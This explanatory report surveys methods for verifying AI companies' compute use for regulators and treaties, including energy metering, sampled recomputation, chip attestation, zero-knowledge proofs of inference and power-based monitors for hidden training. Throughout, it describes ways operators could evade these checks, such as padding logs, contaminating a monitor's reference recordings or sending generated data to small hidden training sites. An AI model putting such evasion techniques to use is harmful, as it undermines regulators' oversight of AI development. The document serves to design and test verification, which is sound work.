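Under Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce it from August 2026. A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may base its estimate on the computational resources it used. A regulator can't assume that the energy figure is an independent check on the compute figure, because the provider may have calculated the energy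 figure from it.

For inference, companies using the documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice report the number of operations in a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. They don't have to report energy because, according to the form, energy use during inference depends on more than the model. These companies are therefore already calculating inference compute for regulators, but only for one sample task, and they don't have to report how much inference they run in a year.

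A separate EU law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each year on their total energy use, the energy used by their computing equipment, their water use and several other quantities. The first reports were due in September 2024. Each report covers a whole site, so it doesn't separate AI from other computing or one tenant from another, and the Commission publishes only combined figures. Authorities could still use the reports as a starting point for checking a company's compute, since the reporting duty and the database already exist.

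### From joules to operations

According to Ansari, some proposals for international agreements would convert a site's energy use into an approximate number of operations. This requires knowing the energy per operation, which changes with how the operator runs the chips.

Luo and colleagues tested a server under different loads, with the same model and chips. The model has 27 billion parameters, so each token takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, not counting attention. When the model answered one request at a time, its two AI chips used 17.5 joules per token, which works out to 324 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. (A joule is one watt for one second, and a watt-hour is 3,600 joules.) When 16 requests arrived every second, the chips drew 802 watts and produced 1,494 tokens a second, which works out to 0.54 joules per token and 9.9 picojoules per operation.

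The table adds the effects of the number format and the chip, using ratios that Yang and Armour measured on a group of models including this one. Those rows are rough because the ratios are averages or ranges across models. The last row is for training on H100s that draw their full 700 watts at 40% utilisation.

| How the chips are running | Picojoules per operation | FLOP per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
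| One request at a time, 16-bit | 324 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| One new request a second, 16-bit | 31 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 16 new requests a second, 16-bit | 9.9 | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| The same load, 8-bit weights | 6.9 | 5.2 × 10²⁰ |
| The same load, 16-bit, two older RTX A6000s | About 20 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| The same load, 16-bit, GH200 | About 7 | 5.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Training on H100s | 1.8 | 2.0 × 10²¹ |

A perfectly accurate reading of one megawatt-hour could therefore represent anything from 1.1 × 10¹⁹ to 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP of inference, a 47-fold range. If the chips were training, it could represent 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Batch size, the number of requests the chips process together, affects this range far more than the chip or the number format. The actual gap between the idle and busy cases is probably larger, because the calculation leaves out the operations for processing prompts, and the busy server processed many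 more prompts.

Energy per operation varies widely because a chip's power draw changes much less than its utilisation. For *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) ran almost 3,000 short training jobs on six kinds of chip. When they raised the batch size from 1 to 128, utilisation rose 36- to 72-fold, but power rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.0. By their averages, an operation at batch size 1 took about 18 to 50 times as much energy as one at batch size 128. Enskat and Wiesner expect the relationship between power and utilisation to be even less simple for text generation than for training.

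Researchers could predict a chip's power from its utilisation to within about 1% when they knew the chip, the number format and the batch size. A regulator has to infer utilisation from power, which is much harder. On an A100, each percentage point of utilisation adds about 4.5 watts. If the sensor reads 200 watts and is wrong by 5%, the inferred utilisation is off by about 2.2 percentage points. If the true utilisation is 1%, the estimate could be about three times the true figure.

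The operator also has some control over how much energy a given amount of computation uses. Luo and colleagues limited each chip's power while it answered one request at a time. Lowering the limit from 400 to 300 watts cut the speed by a factor of 3.1 and raised the energy per token by a factor of 2.5. An operator who wanted to hide how much computation it had done could blame a high electricity bill on a low power limit or on serving users one at a time, and the regulator would need the operator's own logs to disprove it.

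### What a site meter can rule out

Energy is a useful check on accelerator-hours because a busy chip draws at least half its full power even when it does very little arithmetic. Extra chips at work therefore raise a site's metered power whatever they are doing. Suppose a company declares 10,000 H100s at a site. At 1,275 watts each for the chip and its share of the server, and a PUE of 1.1, they can draw at most 14 megawatts. If the site averages 20 megawatts, the company has to explain the other 6, which would be enough for about 4,000 more H100s.

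A meter can also show that a site is too small for a given job. The draft treaty discussed earlier would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At their peak 16-bit rate, which no real run achieves, H100 servers would need about 360 megawatt-hours to reach that limit. A building that draws 100 kilowatts would take 149 days to reach it, or 75 days with 8-bit numbers. At a realistic 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, it would take over a year. On that basis, inspectors could leave most small server rooms alone without asking what their computers do.

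This limit weakens as chips improve, because an inspector who doesn't know which chips are in the building has to assume they are the most efficient ones on sale. The meter also has to cover every source of power. xAI, for example, ran its data centre in Memphis partly on its own gas turbines, and a meter on the grid connection would not have measured that electricity.

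## Checking declared work by proof and recomputation

A site meter gives a verifier an upper limit on how much the chips could have computed. To learn what they did compute, the verifier has to start from the operator's log of models, input text and results. The operator could falsify this log, so researchers have developed ways to check it without trusting the operator. The verifier can rerun some of the work, rely on chips that sign a statement of what they ran, or ask for a mathematical proof with each answer. Each method can show that a declared answer came from a declared model. These methods support a figure for total compute only if the log is complete, and most of them can't detect work the operator left out.

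### Sampled recomputation

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how a verifier could rerun a random part of the declared work. For inference, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The operator saves a record of every request, with the model version, the settings, the input and the output.
2. It turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the record changes, and gives the verifier the hashes. This commits the operator to the records without revealing what they contain.
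3. The verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching records onto a machine that both sides have secured.
4. The machine checks each record against its hash, runs the declared model on the recorded input and compares the results.

If a share f of the records is false and the verifier checks a random sample of n, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When 1% of the records are false, 300 samples give a 95% chance. When only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 samples for the same chance. The required sample size is about the same for a billion records as for a million.

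Treating all records equally could miss most of the compute, because an agent's overnight task may take thousands of times as much computation as a chat reply. Making each record's chance of selection proportional to its declared operations would be better. Then f is the share of declared compute that is false, which is what a regulator cares about.

Rerunning the samples takes little compute. A 20,000-token answer from gpt-oss-120b takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Since the verifier's machine already has the whole answer, it can process the tokens in parallel, as in prefill. At 40% utilisation, one H100 could check 300 such answers in under four minutes.

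The formula assumes that the operator can't predict the sample. Otherwise, the operator could do the sampled work honestly and invent everything else. The verifier therefore has to choose the sample after receiving the hashes, using random numbers that the operator doesn't control. Baker and colleagues warn against letting the operator pick the sample by a fixed rule, such as selecting only records whose hashes fall within a certain range. The operator might be able to make tiny changes to a record until its hash fell where the operator wanted.

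Operators also have to keep the text until the verifier has chosen which work to check. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add at most 0.01% to the cost of inference, so the main obstacle is privacy. They suggest keeping the data for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own.

Even a record that the verifier can reproduce may overstate the compute. An operator hiding some of its work wants to exaggerate the rest, so that it accounts for all the hours the chips were busy. It could list the same job several times, pad a program with pointless calculations that it never ran, or claim that a large model wrote text that a much smaller one could have predicted. The verifier can look for duplicates, examine the program and ask for intermediate results from inside the model. Baker and colleagues think the pointless calculations are the hardest to catch.

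### Why honest machines disagree

The same model can give slightly different results for the same input, mainly because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip splits long sums among many processors, and the order of addition can depend on how many requests the chip is handling.

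These differences are usually tiny, but when two possible next tokens have almost the same probability, one can change which token the model generates, and the rest of the output may then differ too. The verifier can avoid this problem by giving the model the recorded tokens and comparing the scores it assigns to each possible next token, instead of having it generate a new answer.

Baker and colleagues list six causes of variation and a remedy for each:

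| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The software picks tokens at random | Record the seed, the number that determines the random choices |
| The choice of experts depends on other requests in the batch | Rerun the whole batch |
| Rounding depends on the order of addition | Use whole numbers of a fixed precision |
| Chips handle overflow (results too large for the number format) differently | Use a method that doesn't depend on the order |
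| Machines round divisions differently | Agree on one rounding rule |
| Hardware makes a rare error | Repeat the calculation |

Without the seed, an operator can claim that chance produced any token with a probability above zero. Rerunning a whole batch is intrusive because the verifier's machine needs the text of every customer in it. Still, exact recomputation may be feasible. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting by the non-profit FAR.AI, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype there that overcomes the variation.

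If exact agreement isn't possible, the verifier needs a tolerance. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, show how to set one. They ran three-token sequences through seven Llama and Qwen models and added up the differences in the scores for all possible next tokens. The total difference was never more than 10.9 when they changed only the number of requests in the batch. It was at least 471 when they trained a model for one extra step on one piece of text, and at least 3,499 when they converted a model to 8-bit numbers. They recommend a threshold of 15 to 20.

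The gap between honest and dishonest results was wide, but the largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, and the honest runs varied the batch size but not the type of chip. A regulator would have to repeat the measurement for each large model on every type of chip it runs on.

*TOPLOC* takes a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate results that is meant to tolerate differences in chips and in the order of additions. In its tests, it detected every change to the model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms. Prime Intellect, which publishes the code, says the fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A service that generated 10 trillion tokens a month would produce about 80 terabytes of fingerprints each month.

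Even if only one genuine record in 1,000 fails the test, a verifier that checks 300 records and treats any failure as cheating has a 26% chance of accusing an honest operator. If the verifier allowed one failure, it would need to check about 475 records to keep a 95% chance of catching an operator with 1% false records, and it would still wrongly accuse about 8% of honest operators. Repeating any calculation that fails is better, because a random fault is unlikely to occur twice.

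### A system for rival states

In an international agreement, neither government would trust the other's chips or software. Cankaya proposes a system for this case in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Network taps, which are simple devices on a data centre's cables, copy and hash the traffic. The verifier receives only the signed hashes, while the operator keeps the data.

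Later the verifier asks for a random sample, which the operator loads into machines at the site with no outside connection. These machines rerun the work and release only a result in a format both sides agreed on in advance. Several machines from different suppliers repeat the calculations, so one compromised machine can't decide the outcome.

The main advantage over ordinary recomputation is that the taps create the record, which makes it harder for the operator to leave work out. If somebody disconnects a tap, its hashes stop arriving. But a tap can't record calculations that stay inside a single server, so the draft adds other defences, such as optional checks of the chips' memory.

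Cankaya assumes that a cheating government wants to stay hidden, so one detection is enough to ruin its plan. This makes even light sampling useful. If 1% of records are false, a sample of 30 records a month has only a 26% chance of including a false one in a given month, but a 97% chance over a year.

Nobody has built the system the draft describes. Cankaya thinks it could "in principle" use existing components, cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors and be ready to install within weeks or months. But the draft leaves hard questions to outside experts, including how much secret computing would matter and how the two sides could agree on whether a mismatch was cheating or a malfunction.

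Baker and colleagues are more cautious about taps. A link between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. They also say nobody has yet solved the problem of confirming, from the captured traffic, that a cluster ran only the declared program. Cankaya would mostly rely on the text going in and out, which takes up far less space but reveals less about what happened in between.

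Cankaya also doubts that compute totals are enough for an international agreement. A government could run an approved model for a forbidden purpose without changing its compute total, so the system is designed to identify every run of a model. A regulator who only enforces a cap on compute doesn't need that much detail.

### Attestation by the chip

A verifier can also use remote attestation to check what software a machine runs. The machine's chip contains a secret key, and the manufacturer has certified the matching public key. When the machine starts, it hashes its software, and the chip signs the hash with its secret key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this can show that nobody has altered the code and that the machine has loaded the expected model.

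Baker and colleagues would extend this to quantities of compute. Approved software on each chip would issue a signed certificate for every job, stating how many chip-hours the job took. The chip would also keep a secure count of its certificates, so an operator who deleted one would have to explain the gap. This is one of the few proposals that test whether a log is complete as well as accurate. An operator could get around it by connecting chips that run the approved software to chips that don't, so the approved chips would have to check the chips they are connected to.

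The verifier has to trust whoever designed the chip and manages the keys. That may be acceptable when a European regulator inspects a startup that rents Nvidia chips, but Google designs many of its own AI chips, so in an inspection of Google, the company would be vouching for its own evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could strip a few chips layer by layer and scan them for hidden circuits.

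Confidential computing, the protected mode that makes attestation possible on current AI chips, offers little defence against a skilled attacker with physical access to the hardware. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, it is also usually unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. On an H100, confidential computing disables the performance counters, so a regulator may have to choose between knowing which software ran and knowing how busy the chip was.

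### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing all the numbers in it. For inference, the company first commits to a model's weights. It then attaches a proof to an answer, showing that a model with exactly those weights produced that answer from the given input. The verifier never sees the weights and doesn't need a machine that could run the model.

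The basic method is to check a long calculation at random points. Suppose a company claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers gives a third. The verifier multiplies a random list of numbers by the first two tables in turn, then multiplies the same list by the third and compares the results. This takes much less time than repeating the full multiplication, and if the third table is wrong, the results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems apply similar checks to a whole model and use cryptography to keep the weights secret.

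Producing a proof takes far more computation than checking one, and published proving times are easy to misread. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves "GPT-2 inference" in under 25 seconds, but GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proof covers a single token. The headline time in *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) is 43 seconds, but it covers only one of GPT-2's 12 layers. All 12 take 8.6 minutes, or 3.2 minutes when 12 processes share the work. Much of this time is setup that later proofs can reuse, leaving about 76 seconds of proving for each request.

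DeepProve generates proofs for complete answers from GPT-2 at 174 tokens a minute and from Google's Gemma 3 at 86. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading proof generation over several machines raises the top speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 proves about 110 tokens a second.

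The table compares the four systems, assuming that each GPT-2 test used the smallest version, with 124 million parameters.

| System | Active parameters | Proving time | Time per billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | 0.124 billion | Under 25 s per token | Under 200 s |
| NanoZK, after setup | 0.124 billion | 76 s per request | 610 s |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | 0.124 billion | 0.34 s per token | 2.8 s |
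| FlashProve | 17 billion | 0.009 s per token | 0.0005 s |

By this measure FlashProve is about 5,000 times as fast as DeepProve. Better mathematics doesn't account for the whole difference, because the systems ran on different hardware. FlashProve used an H100, for example, while NanoZK used an ordinary processor. Wang argues that NanoZK's proving time per layer would stay the same for larger models, but the widest layer tested was 768 numbers wide, compared with 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B.

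FlashProve is fastest when it proves 24 requests together. When it proves one request at a time, its speed falls to 17 tokens a second, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. That is a big improvement since February 2026, when Pal and colleagues described proofs as thousands of times slower than inference. But a company that used 10,000 chips to serve customers would still need at least 720,000 more to prove every answer.

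Random sampling keeps the amount of proving manageable. If the company commits to all its records and proves only those the verifier picks at random, proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about 46 minutes. The proofs would total 5.6 gigabytes, and an ordinary processor could check each one in about 20 seconds. Cankaya treats proofs as the backup plan for the isolated machines in the MIRI system, to be used when the technology is ready.

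The main obstacle now may be request length. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, while the coding agents that Zhu and colleagues logged typically had about 119,000 tokens of earlier text at each step. The startup Attestable has a limit of 16,000 tokens. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable's early results reached 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which suggests a speed per parameter similar to FlashProve's.

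The software also needs more checking. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the FlashProve protocol accepts only true statements. But the system has three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code), and Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise they all match. The code that produces the proofs hasn't been formally checked, but this is a smaller problem because a sound checking program would reject a bad proof whatever produced it.

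*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between proof and recomputation. The company commits to the intermediate results of a calculation, and the verifier checks a random selection of them to see whether each follows from the earlier ones. This is much faster than a full proof, which can take minutes, and it worked on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. However, the verifier may miss an error because it checks only a sample.

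### From checked records to a compute total

Suppose a company processes 100 trillion tokens in a month but logs only 60 trillion, and every record in the log is genuine. A verifier could check them all by recomputation or proof and find nothing wrong. In the detection formula, f is the share of logged records that are false, so missing records don't affect it. Razzaq reports that Anthropic hopes such proofs could help regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference. A proof can confirm that the company produced a certain answer, but not what the same chips did for the rest of the day.

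Checked records are still useful for measuring compute. They show which model the company used and how many tokens it processed, so the verifier can calculate how many operations the declared work required. Baker and colleagues propose then comparing this number with a separate estimate of all the computation the chips did, which they call compute accounting.

Repeated calculations make the comparison harder. Suppose a training run requires 6 × 10²³ operations, but the chips carry out 8 × 10²³ because they repeat some calculations. A verifier who doesn't allow for this will find 2 × 10²³ unexplained operations at an honest site. But if the verifier does allow for it, an operator can store the results instead of repeating the calculations and secretly use the 2 × 10²³ operations it saves for other work.

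One of Baker and colleagues' solutions is to ignore the repeated operations and account for chip-hours instead:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

At 5% utilisation, 1,000 H100s do about 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 24,000 chip-hours, or one day. If 5% is the highest utilisation achievable for this work, the declared operations account for all the hours. If the verifier assumes that 10% is possible, 12,000 hours look suspicious even though the operator is honest. If the verifier assumes 5% but the operator can reach 10%, the operator can finish its declared work in half the time and secretly use the other 12,000 hours. Baker and colleagues would set the assumed utilisation high and help honest operators reach it.

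Another solution is to use power and other measurements to estimate how many operations the chips carried out, then limit how far that estimate may exceed the declared number. Baker and colleagues think this is easier for inference than for training because, by default, inference doesn't repeat calculations. That seems too optimistic, because rejected drafts and padding also add operations, and energy use is a poor measure of the number of operations.

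An operator could also exploit measurements that may fit several kinds of work. Suppose the readings show that one server did either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and that another did either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could do 200 units of each job, declare only 100 of each, which fits the readings, and keep the other half of the results secret. Baker and colleagues would reject such a declaration if swapping the jobs between the servers could have produced more of both.

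They also suggest comparing each chip's pattern of power use with the pattern expected from its declared job, which requires outside sensors. For a regulator without such sensors, accounting for chip-hours seems most practical. An inspector can count the hours and run the declared model on a test machine to see what utilisation it reaches. But utilisation depends heavily on how many requests the chips handle at once. Recomputing the records can confirm each answer's content and length, but not how many other requests the chip was handling at the time.

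## Detecting undeclared work with outside sensors

Recomputation and proofs can't reveal work that an operator leaves out of its log. To solve this completeness problem, the verifier needs a signal that doesn't come from the log, such as the electric current flowing into a chip.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses "completeness" in a narrower sense, to mean that inspectors have accounted for every chip that could train a model. A complete count of inference requires that too, because operators can keep whole sites secret as well as leave out work on chips the verifier knows about.

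### A probe on one chip

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested whether current alone can reveal undeclared work on a known chip. Kimpson placed a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around a supply cable of an Nvidia H200. He recorded 23.4 hours of current, at about 200,000 readings a second, while the chip was idle, running inference or training a model.

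Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each one by 25 features of its rhythm and frequencies. Kimpson then fitted a program to windows of permitted work (idling, prefill and decode), with no examples of training. The program scores how unusual each new window is and flags it if the score is higher than 95% of the scores from separate recordings of permitted work. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows are flagged.

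The program flagged at least 99.9% of windows of prohibited training. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor on a day of recordings that included 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. It detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. (An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, so the delay comes from the other 141.)

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. Only 28 minutes were declared inference, all of it decode. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but Kimpson calculates that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would be far too many at a large site, because with a probe on each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day.

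An alarm doesn't prove that anyone trained a model, because the monitor tests only whether work matches the declaration. It was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chip was doing after an alarm.

The alternative is a classifier that learns from labelled examples of both training and inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, built one for a single H200. It distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. But a later version labelled all the ordinary prefill as training when Kimpson tried it on the new recordings.

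In these and similar studies, attempts to disguise training sometimes made it harder to detect, though several of these attempts slowed the operator down or required extra computation.

Unlike the chip's own sensors, an outside probe doesn't depend on the operator's software. But Gargiulo and Kulp note that it requires physical access to the hardware, and probably inspectors who stay on site.

### When the reference recording is wrong

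The monitor's accuracy depends on the quality of its reference, the recordings of permitted work. Some mistakes in the reference would be obvious to an inspector. When Kimpson built the reference from decode alone, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

If somebody trains a model while the reference recordings are being made, the monitor can later miss training. Training gets unusually high scores, and the program sets its threshold so that 5% of the reference scores lie above it. If training makes up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold rises to the level of training and the monitor stops flagging it. If the recordings the program learns from include training, the program treats it as normal. Either way, the failure is hard to notice because the monitor stays quiet during permitted work, as a working monitor would.

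An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, Kimpson left idling out of the recordings used to train the program but included it in those used to set the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and spread it over several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of decode from other days. The verifier should also run known training from time to time to check that the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the honest mistake, since the monitor in that case flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. But a monitor can pass this check and still miss training that looks more like the declared work.

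### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson's experiment used one chip and one model with 168 million parameters. A data centre runs many models, much larger than this one, under changing loads, and the reference would have to include every kind of declared work. Kimpson didn't test how the effort of recording grows with the number of workloads, or whether one probe could monitor several chips.

Verifiers are more likely to have a power meter on a rack or a building than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) expect such a meter to take about ten readings a second, compared with ten million for Gargiulo and Kulp's probe. Power supplies also smooth the signal, and other jobs in the building add their own power draw to it.

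Training may still be detectable because the chips work in step. They draw a lot of power while they calculate, then less while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because requests arrive and finish at different times. The training cycle can speed up or slow down during a run, for example when a chip overheats, so the method tracks these changes.

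In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training while wrongly flagging 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run. That is about three false alarms a day for each meter. The meter must take at least two readings a second, which rules out the 15-minute or hourly data that utilities collect from most commercial customers. The simulated power readings came from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms.

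### Kind of work, not amount

These methods identify what kind of work a chip is doing, not how much of it. The coils on the H200s detect only changes in current, so they can't measure the steady part, which the verifier would need to calculate energy use. The features Kimpson's program uses also don't depend on the size of the signal, so the program would probably not detect a chip doing twice as many operations in the same pattern.

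A power meter does measure total energy, but it is a poor guide to the number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could fail to rule out on an Nvidia A100. The hidden work has to fit within two limits:

energy limit = (h × (declared cost, high − low) + overhead) ÷ hidden cost

time limit = (1 − h) × speed ratio

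Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. Energy use is in picojoules per operation. The overhead is the uncertainty in the chip's non-arithmetic power use, divided by the number of operations per second it could do at full speed. The speed ratio is the chip's speed in the hidden work's number format divided by its speed in the declared work's format.

In the worst case, h is 0.42. A declared 16-bit operation takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, a range of 1.09. The overhead is about 0.13, and a hidden 8-bit operation takes at least 0.51. The energy limit is therefore (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51, or about 1.16. The chip runs twice as fast in 8-bit, so the time limit is also about 1.16. The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in 16-bit. This is a cautious upper bound, but in a real test, Kimpson and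 colleagues ran hidden work equal to 41% of capacity without raising the energy reading above an honest level.

The bound falls to 5.9% only if the verifier reruns the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed and assumes that any hidden work resembles particular AI calculations. Nobody yet has a deployable way to confirm the clock speed, and without it the bound stays near 100%. The study covers only one type of chip and gives no bound for a whole site. Even if 5.9% applied to a whole site, it would be too loose to enforce a pause on training, because a banned run can fit on 1% of a large site's chips.

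Sensors are therefore more useful for checking labels than for counting. They could help show whether chip-hours that a company reported as inference were used for training. They probably couldn't show whether the inference was for a customer or the company's own researchers, because both use the same prefill and decode steps.

### What power, registries and inspections can bound

A verifier can still use a site's electricity consumption to set an upper limit on its computation. Suppose a site draws an average of 5 megawatts for 30 days and the verifier believes it contains H100s. Parshall estimates that each H100 uses about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, and that cooling adds 30–110%. For an upper limit, the verifier should assume the least cooling, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The site could then run about 3,850 H100s, which could do 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days at their peak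 16-bit rate, just under the EU's training threshold.

If the verifier doesn't know which chips are inside, the limit is much higher. Nvidia's most efficient liquid-cooled servers need about half as much power for the same 16-bit work, which doubles the limit to about 2 × 10²⁵. Their chips are also four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which raises the limit to about 8 × 10²⁵.

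A chip registry can remove most of this uncertainty. If it lists 3,000 H100s at the site and an inspector finds that many, the 16-bit limit falls to 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The inspector should also check what else uses power there, because the meter reading alone is consistent with about 850 more chips.

Registries and inspections can also miss small sites. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lets owners leave clusters of fewer than about 16 H100s unregistered. Sixteen H100s running at their peak 16-bit rate would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so one such site matters little for a limit on training. But many small sites could add up to a lot of inference, because they can answer separate requests without exchanging data.

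Parshall argues that electricity data could help find undeclared AI chips. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and the chips run day and night. Most businesses use much less power when they are closed. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a nearly constant load.

Utilities have found loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at up to 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate. The utility, BC Hydro, used readings from power lines and customers' meters to locate the missing electricity and cut the theft by over 80%. An AI site that pays its bills would be harder to find this way because no electricity would be missing. Investigators would have to rely on its unusual pattern of use. Parshall leaves out sites that generate their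 own power.

Meter data would leave some cases unresolved, so in many of Parshall's scenarios a verifier would also need to make roughly 30,000 physical inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out.

### Starting with inference-only sites

Some proposals would avoid much of this monitoring by making certain sites physically unsuitable for training. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for managing the arrival of superintelligence, would start verification with sites that can run only inference. The team behind the scenario AI 2027 published it in July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, who also wrote the proposals on compute reporting discussed earlier, co-wrote the plan (Tremlett, 2026).

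The plan relies on the fact that racks of chips exchange updates to the model's weights during training, but mostly receive and send text during inference. Suppose a regulator limits each rack to 10 megabytes a second. A rack that writes a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs only 4 megabytes a second, but sending one update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take 28 hours. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference.

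Others also see converting sites to inference only as a good place to begin. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests it as the first demonstration. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with AI 2040 co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, include a call for engineers to build conversion kits. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers several restrictions, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, and estimates that any one of them would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. It guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, giving governments time to build something better.

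Elizabeth Lui warned in December 2026 against putting most of the effort into inference-only verification. One good reason for caution is that inference can produce training data. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation can go into generating trial answers, so a verified site could generate the answers and send them to a small hidden site for training. A bandwidth limit wouldn't stop this, because the data leaves as ordinary text.

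The hidden site could be very small. In the earlier synthetic-data example, the training itself took only 6 × 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation could complete in 110 days.

If inference-only sites work as AI 2040 proposes, every chip-hour at such a site would be inference, so a regulator could add up the hours without classifying jobs or trusting the operator's labels. But if much of the text these sites generate is used to train new models, the same hours also contribute to training, and the EU's rules would already count many of them toward training. The regulator would then need to know who received the text and what they did with it, which neither a power meter nor a bandwidth limit can show.

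Converting a few sites seems a sensible first pilot, because inspectors can check cables and bandwidth limits more easily than a company's logs. But those sites should still have to report what their inference is for.

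## Auditing a company's total compute

A report on what a company uses inference for has to cover every chip the company uses, because otherwise it could move work to sites that nobody inspects. On 10 November 2026, Lifland proposed the verified compute allocation disclosure, a regular report, checked by an outside auditor, of how a company divides its compute. Dean and Larsen published a detailed procedure a week later.

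According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm that the company uses its disclosed compute as it claims and that it has no other compute. Publishing the results would be useful, but Lifland regards only the audit as essential.

### From a log to published shares

The procedure starts with a database that accounts for every chip-hour. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For inference, it also gives the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. Entries for research link to the code, the datasets and any agent that started the job, such as a coding agent. The company also logs transcripts, except for customers whose contracts forbid storing their text.

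The company then converts the compute from its different chips to one unit and sorts the jobs into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand. "Capabilities" compute is compute used for any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments, data generation, training and the internal inference that supports them. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition, but they think this is tolerable as long as companies can't get large capability gains from work in other categories.

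One proposal is to publish the share of compute in each category every two weeks, along with the estimated error, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of about 30 projects outside capabilities research, sampled at random and weighted by compute. Suppose a company reports 11% of its compute as other research, but one percentage point of that is really capabilities research. A sample of 30 is large enough, because it has a 94% chance of including some of the mislabelled work. Recognising that work from a description the company wrote is harder.

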